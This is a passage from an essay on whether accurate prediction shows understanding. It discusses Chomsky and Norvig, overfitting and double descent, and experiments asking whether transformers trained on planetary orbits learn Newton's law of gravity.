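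Chomsky attacked this attitude in the study of language. At a 2011 MIT symposium, he said that statistical work on language had introduced a notion of success "novel in the history of science", namely "approximating unanalyzed data". He had contrasted such work with physics in a lecture the year before. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* transcribes part of it. One of his examples is a physics department that gives up on theory and films what happens outside the window. With enough film, the department might forecast the view better than physicists can, but it would not be doing physics.

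Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied to Chomsky in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He sides with Breiman and doubts that nature's mechanism always has a simple description. He agrees with Chomsky that engineering success is not the goal of science, but argues that it is evidence, though not proof, that a model is good science, because it shows that something in the model is working. He adds that science consists of gathering facts and making theories, that neither can progress alone, and that Chomsky puts too much emphasis on theory.

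The history of astronomy partly supports both Chomsky and Norvig. The Babylonians came close to Chomsky's film department, since they forecast the planets from old records without ever finding out what the planets were doing. But thinking about causes would not have led Kepler to the ellipse without two decades of Brahe's measurements. Norvig's claim that success is evidence seems correct, though how much a model's success shows depends on what it succeeded at.

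### What a held-out test can miss

Kepler fitted his trial model of Mars to four oppositions, and it then matched eight others, which is the kind of test Breiman recommends. But the model also put Mars at the wrong distances, and Kepler would not have discovered this by testing it on a hundred more oppositions.

Myrvold and Harper give a simpler, artificial example. They generate 100 noisy points from the bell-shaped curve 10·exp(−x²), with x between −1 and 1, and fit them with a sum of sines and cosines that repeats every 2 units. A sum with five terms fits well, and adding more leads to overfitting. New points from the same range will confirm that five terms are about right. But because the sum repeats, its value at x = 2 is the same as at x = 0, about 10, while the true curve has fallen to 0.18.

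In both cases, the modeller could have discovered the fault by testing on another kind of data, such as distances or values of x beyond 1. It is harder to check what a model implies about an intervention. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly mention an equation that predicts cancer rates from the number of ashtrays. It might work very well in towns the statistician had never studied, because smokers own ashtrays everywhere. If the government banned ashtrays, the equation would forecast a large fall in cancer, but people would go on smoking. No town's records would reveal the problem as long as ashtrays and smoking were correlated in every town.

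High accuracy on new cases of the same kind is therefore good evidence that a model is not overfitted, but weak evidence about anything else. The same limit applies to Akaike's score, which estimates that accuracy without a second set of data.

### More parameters than data

Counting parameters is not a reliable way to predict how well a large neural network will do on new data. Freeborn describes experiments from 2017 by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who trained networks to sort photographs into categories. One network had about 1.65 million parameters and learned from 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. It sorted all 50,000 correctly, and then about 86% of a new set. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, the same network again learned all 50,000, but it was right on only about 10% of new pictures, the same as guessing.

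Akaike's score would be absurd here. Even with a perfect fit, the network's log-likelihood cannot exceed 0, so its score is at best about −1,650,000. Someone who gives every category a probability of 1/10 has no parameters to fit and scores

50,000 × log(1/10) ≈ −115,000

By this reasoning, blind guessing should predict better than a network that is right 86% of the time. Forster notes that the theorem does not apply when there are more parameters than data, so this error does not count against it. Philosophers had treated such cases as the clearest examples of overfitting, where a perfect fit is no evidence for the model.

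Adding parameters can even have the opposite effect from what statisticians expected. As a network gets larger, its errors on new data often fall, then rise until the network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again, a pattern called *double descent*.

Some writers call the harmless overfitting of these networks "benign overfitting". *What is overfitting* (2021) traces the puzzle to two meanings of the word. Overfitting can mean fitting old data at the expense of new, which a network that predicts well has not done. It can also mean using a more complicated model than the data seem to justify. These networks do overfit in that sense, and their good predictions are surprising only to someone who expects simpler models to do better.

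That expectation was reasonable for polynomials, where the one curve that passes exactly through every point often swings wildly between them. A very large network can fit the same points in countless ways, some smooth and some not, and its accuracy on new data depends on which fit training produces. The training method can therefore matter more than the number of parameters.

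## Neural networks trained on planetary orbits

Many different fits can score well on new cases of the same kind, so a good score does not show which one a network has found. Some AI researchers nevertheless think that good predictions are strong evidence of understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality", a remark that Queloz and Beckmann quote. A *token* is a unit, such as a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. In Sutskever's example, a model predicting who committed the crime in a detective story has to follow the facts, lies and motives of that particular story, because a stock guess such as "the butler" would often be wrong.

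Orbits are a good place to test this claim because we know exactly what produced the data. If a network trained only to predict positions came to use forces and masses, it would have gone from something like Kepler's astronomy to something like Newton's.

Earlier systems had more helpful structure built in. In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network with a narrow middle layer on the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, and it learned to store the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data with a network that had his laws of motion built in. *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar approach to Einstein's theory. Its network learns one function, and a fixed mathematical rule then gives the equations of motion. The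 resulting orbits slowly turn by the correct amount, as Mercury's does. Training error was a poor guide to the accuracy of the orbits. It fell faster on data that included many bodies moving fast enough to escape, but the orbits were more accurate when the data included more of the slower bodies that stay in orbit.

Networks can therefore find laws when people specify the right kind of law in advance. It is less clear what a general-purpose network does without such hints.

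### A transformer that predicts orbits

Keyon Vafa and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They trained a *transformer* with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones.

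On solar systems that were not in the training data, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. A high score is easy to get here because planets move little in one step. According to the team's error figures, a forecast that every planet stays where it was would score at least 0.998. The transformer's average squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this forecast's at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

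### The inductive bias probe

To find out what lay behind this accuracy, Vafa's team devised the *inductive bias probe*. A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when limited data allow many. Every learner needs one, because a few examples never settle by themselves how the rest will go. The probe gives the network a few examples of something new and examines how it fills in the gaps:

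1. Choose the quantities that ought to matter. In Newton's theory, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the *state* of a solar system.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a planet's x-coordinate plus twice its velocity in the y direction, and give its value for 100 examples.
3. Retrain a copy of the network on those examples, and have it predict the quantity for other solar systems.
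4. Repeat this with 100 sets of examples, and see which pairs of inputs tend to get similar answers.

A hundred examples are not enough to determine a single right answer for each prediction. But a learner that works with the state should give similar answers for two solar systems in nearly the same state, even if they reached it by different routes. For comparison, the team gave the true state to a simple model, which they call an *oracle*. Unlike the oracle, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

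This shows that the transformer could not readily use the state for a new purpose, whereas Newton used the law he had derived from the planets' motion to explain the tides. The transformer could still contain information about the state in a form that retraining on 100 examples can't easily reach.

The probe also seems useful for predicting how well a network will do at new tasks. When Vafa's team applied it to networks trained on the board game Othello, those with better scores tended to do better at tasks such as working out which player had more pieces on the board. The correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, depending on the task and the measure of success.

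### Five samples and five laws of gravity

The team then tested whether the transformer could learn to predict the force. They retrained it on our solar system and gave it the true force for 1% of the observations. Its force predictions for the rest were poor, although it predicted the planets' paths very well.

In a larger version of the experiment, they retrained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then took five random samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, on each.

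| | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. None of the five formulas contains all three quantities, and three leave out the distance. When the team repeated the search on the oracle's predictions, they got Newton's law all five times.

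They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This may read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the same retrained network, and if the numbers follow no simple rule, a formula search will return a different meaningless formula each time. It is safer to conclude that the transformer's forces do not obey Newton's law. The oracle received the masses, positions and velocities directly, whereas the transformer had to work them out from the paths. The oracle's success therefore shows that the formula search works, but not that a network could have worked out those quantities.

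### Data that Kepler's laws already explain

The planets in these simulations do not pull on one another, so each follows an exact ellipse. Their positions come from Kepler's equation, which converts time into a place on the ellipse. Within any one solar system, Kepler's three laws therefore predict every planet's motion. The star's mass matters only because it sets the ratio of period squared to distance cubed, and a network could learn that ratio from any planet in the system.

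The transformer's training data came from an equation for ellipses, so nothing in the training rewarded it for going beyond Kepler. Newton had other kinds of evidence, including moons, falling stones, comets and the mutual disturbances of Jupiter and Saturn. If the "underlying reality" behind a token is whatever produced it, the reality here was that equation, and the transformer's failure to find a force is weak evidence against Sutskever's claim. The low score on the probe is harder to explain this way. In Kepler's astronomy too, two planets with the same position and velocity round the same star have the same future, so the transformer does not seem to have had a tidy Keplerian model either.

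The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the paths in these data, so the transformer had no way to learn which planets were heavy. Vafa's team partly allowed for this by including two true force values from every solar system in the test, since only the distance changes from one moment to the next within a system. The team also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in which each body visibly moves the other. The search still produced a wrong formula, m₁/exp(r), so the missing masses are probably not the main reason for the failure.

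### Three changes to the network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the causes of this failure and tried to remove them. They used simpler simulations, with a single planet orbiting a sun that always had the same mass.

Liu and colleagues first looked at how the network receives positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, as if it were a word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. The trained transformer had learned this only roughly. The best linear formula for reading a coordinate from its token had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map of space can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

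The bins were also coarse. Each was 100/7,000, or about 0.0143, astronomical units wide (one unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun). If the Earth repeated its previous week's step in a straight line, it would end up about 0.0145 units from its true position, so the Sun's pull shifts it by only about one bin. Many of the simulated planets were much farther out. At 21 units, the middle of the range, the pull of a star like the Sun is 441 times weaker, and rounding hides its weekly effect. The transformer could therefore detect the bend in such a path only over a long stretch, which favours fitting a curve.

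Vafa's team had also tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked less well, apparently because errors build up as each forecast becomes part of the input for the next. In Liu's first attempts, planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this by teaching the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every size of training set.

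The third change limited how many past positions the network received. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's position and velocity determine what it does next, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. Liu and colleagues therefore compared networks that received only the last two positions with others that received up to 100. In each, they searched for linear formulas that could calculate physical quantities from the network's internal numbers.

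| Positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

The network that receives two positions is called Newtonian, and the one that receives 100 is called Keplerian. The Keplerian network appears to fit an ellipse to all 100 positions and predict later positions along it.

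The Keplerian network also predicts better, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the network that represents the force less well. A long record helps because it averages out small errors. If a forecast uses only two positions and the older one is off by 0.001, the estimated step is also off by 0.001. After 50 steps the forecast is off by about 0.05, even if we ignore gravity. The same error in one of 100 positions matters much less.

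### What two positions force a network to compute

Liu and colleagues write that such choices determine whether an AI becomes "a curve-fitter or a physicist". But a network that sees only two positions has little alternative to calculating the acceleration. Without any force, a planet would repeat its last step. The Sun's pull changes the result by the acceleration times the square of the time step:

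r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) + acceleration × Δt²

This is much like Newton's proof of the area law, in which a planet moves in a straight line between tugs towards the Sun. In Liu's simulations the time step is 0.2, and the acceleration at distance r is 1/r². Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Repeating the step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The Sun's pull moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the Sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

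The two positions supply everything in this formula except the acceleration, so a network that predicts well has to supply the acceleration in some form. The formula also works in reverse:

acceleration ≈ [r(next) − 2r(now) + r(before)] / Δt²

Anyone who can read three successive positions of a planet from inside the network can approximate its acceleration by adding and subtracting them. The approximation fails when a planet passes very close to the Sun, but it works well over much of most orbits. An R² of 0.999 for the force may therefore show little more than that the network predicts the next position accurately.

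The network was also trained on a sun of fixed mass. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not how fast that velocity is changing, so the network can't work out from them how strongly a particular star pulls. If the stars had different masses, as they do in Vafa's simulations, it would need at least a third position. It may therefore have learned only a good map of one sun's pull at the distances in its training data, from 0.1 to 3.6 units. If that sun lost half its mass, the network would go on predicting the old pull. Placing a planet 10 units away would test whether it had learned anything like an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has found the mechanism would cope with cases quite unlike its training data.

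Their experiment shows that simple design choices can change which quantities a network calculates. But they knew the form of Newton's equation when they chose two positions, so the choice was a hint, though a much milder one than building in the laws of motion.

### Physical quantities inside a network

Even when a quantity is easy to read from a network, the network may not have learned it. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained networks on videos of a swinging pendulum and searched their internal numbers for a quantity that stays constant during each swing, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum. The search found quantities that correlated with energy at 0.967 to 0.975 in three trained networks, but also at 0.17 to 0.908 in six untrained ones. An untrained network's internal numbers can still preserve the pendulum's angle and speed,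 which a flexible enough formula can turn into energy. By the same reasoning, the R² values of about 0.9 in Liu's experiment may mean little, and the rise to 0.999 is more interesting.

Bao also tested whether the quantity mattered to the forecasts. It stayed nearly constant as long as the trained networks received real video, but drifted when they generated the next frames themselves. When Bao pushed it back towards its starting value at every step, the forecast error fell by about 3% in all three networks. Holding random quantities constant usually made the forecasts much worse, although in one of the networks some random quantities helped more than the energy did. A network can apparently learn a law of physics from data and still violate it in its own predictions.

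Success at a task can hide such faults. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three leading AI systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart with a swinging pole. Each system has a *world model*, an internal representation of the machine's state and of how actions change it. When working from camera images, two of the systems could earn high rewards even though their world models' forecasts went wrong within a few steps. When one of these two had to plan with its world model alone, without the other learned parts that judge situations and choose actions, its rewards fell sharply on the two tasks where its forecasts were worst.

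### Real but fragmented understanding

Freeborn argues that networks often have real but fragmented understanding. On this account, a system understands a property of its subject if it contains an adequate internal model, the model tracks the property without memorising the data, stable links connect the model to the world, and the system can use the model to derive predictions.

By this standard, Vafa's transformer seems to have some understanding of orbits, since it predicts the motions of planets in solar systems that weren't in its training data. Even Freeborn's simplest network for Mars, which turns dates directly into positions, counts as a minimal case because it captures the rhythm of the retrograde loops. But Freeborn deliberately leaves causes out of the account, so a network can meet the standard without providing any information about what would happen if the Sun lost half its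 mass.

According to Freeborn's *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis*, networks tend to learn many rules that each work reliably in a limited range of cases but do not form a unified whole. For example, language models often do arithmetic by combining rules of thumb that work for small numbers and fail more often as the numbers get larger. Freeborn thinks such patchworks are common partly because a flexible network can fit its data without finding any general principle, and training rewards only the fit.

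A patchwork can sometimes turn into a general rule. Freeborn trained a transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The training data included the answers for 60% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs. The network soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Its internal scores had also become much simpler, in a way that reflected the sum of the two numbers. The training included a penalty on large parameters, which favours simple solutions. Without this penalty, networks like this can go on memorising indefinitely.

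According to Freeborn, the parts of a unified theory are connected, so evidence for one part supports the others. When Kepler corrected the Earth's orbit, he could improve the predictions for every planet, whereas correcting one part of a patchwork leaves the rest unchanged. Vafa's experiment with forces comes close to testing this directly. If the transformer had had a unified model of gravity, the true forces for 1% of the observations should have been enough for it to predict the forces correctly for the other 99%.

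Experiments with the board game Othello show how a network can have a model that serves one purpose but not another. Freeborn describes one in which researchers trained a network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. A second, small network could then determine the contents of each square from the first one's internal numbers, with an error of only about 2%. When the researchers altered those numbers to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to ones that were legal in that position, so the network was using its internal board. But when Vafa's team retrained networks of another type to output the board, the result was often wrong, though the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Those networks seemed to recover little more of the board than they needed to choose a legal move.

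Freeborn's hypothesis fits all of these results, but "fractured" could describe almost anything between memorising a table and finding Newton's laws. The hypothesis would be hard to refute without a way to measure how fractured a network is, and the inductive bias probe could be a first step towards one.

### Prediction without theory

Shalyt and colleagues, who are concerned with what physicists will learn from such systems, argue that AI has repeated the history of physics in reverse. Early programs such as BACON searched for explicit formulas, as Kepler did. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict accurately without producing a formula. Shalyt and colleagues compare them to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for predicting eclipses and planetary positions. They present this as a recent shift in researchers'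 aims, not as a general law, and some groups still build programs that look for equations.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned to forecast from past weather data, without the equations of fluid motion that conventional forecasts use. Such systems often beat conventional ones. Weather suits this approach because meteorologists have decades of records, and tomorrow usually resembles many of the days in them. Kutz and colleagues note that enough data can turn a prediction problem into one of filling gaps between known cases. A storm stronger than any in the records lies outside those cases, so a good average score over ordinary days is little evidence that the system would forecast it well. A forecast based on the physics of fluids could also be wrong about such a storm, but its equations do not depend on how strong past storms were.

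Many researchers would say that a forecast only needs to be accurate, whether or not it contains a theory. Shalyt and colleagues accept this for some subjects. There may be no simple theory of how proteins fold, for example, so accurate predictions may be the best anyone can get. Planetary astronomy could be a misleading guide to such subjects, because the Sun outweighs all the other bodies and a model with only a few numbers works very well. But Shalyt and colleagues warn against giving up the search for a theory too early, because a predictor's success doesn't show whether a simpler theory exists. When a predictor fails, its makers also have nothing specific to reject and can only train it again.

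In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) also hold that prediction alone is not discovery. They propose building AI systems around reusable mechanisms. Newton's law of gravitation was reusable in this sense, since he could apply the same law he used for the planets to a comet.

### What general-purpose models can do

These experiments do not settle what the general-purpose AI models of late 2026 can do. Vafa's transformer was small by current standards and was trained only on coordinates. General-purpose models have been trained on textbooks that state Newton's laws, so they do not have to rediscover the law of gravity to use it.

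They do have to notice when it applies. In 2025 Vafa's team gave three such models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor. Yet the task is easy for anyone who thinks of Newton's law. In the team's printed example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The square of its distance from the Sun is

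26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728

and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. By Newton's law, this product stays the same along the whole orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the square of the distance is 657, so the missing number should be

0.0212/657 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Some more recent AI results are far more impressive. Shalyt and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI model that disproved Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics, and they count the result among those in which AI went beyond prior knowledge. But they say no AI has yet made a discovery in physics by introducing a new principle or mathematical framework, as Einstein did with general relativity.

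Shalyt and colleagues describe a test of whether AI could do this, proposed by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The test is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A project called Machina Mirabilis has recently attempted this. If AI systems could pass tests like this one but still failed to find new laws of physics, Shalyt and colleagues think the failure would suggest that the remaining laws are too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find easily.

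The model would have a good start. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit turns in a way they couldn't explain. Matching Mercury's 43″ would not be enough to pass, since Newcomb had already done that by changing one number in Newton's law. The bending of starlight by the Sun would be a better check, because Einstein's 1911 calculation gave only about half the correct angle. A model that derived the full angle from its own theory would have gone beyond its training data.
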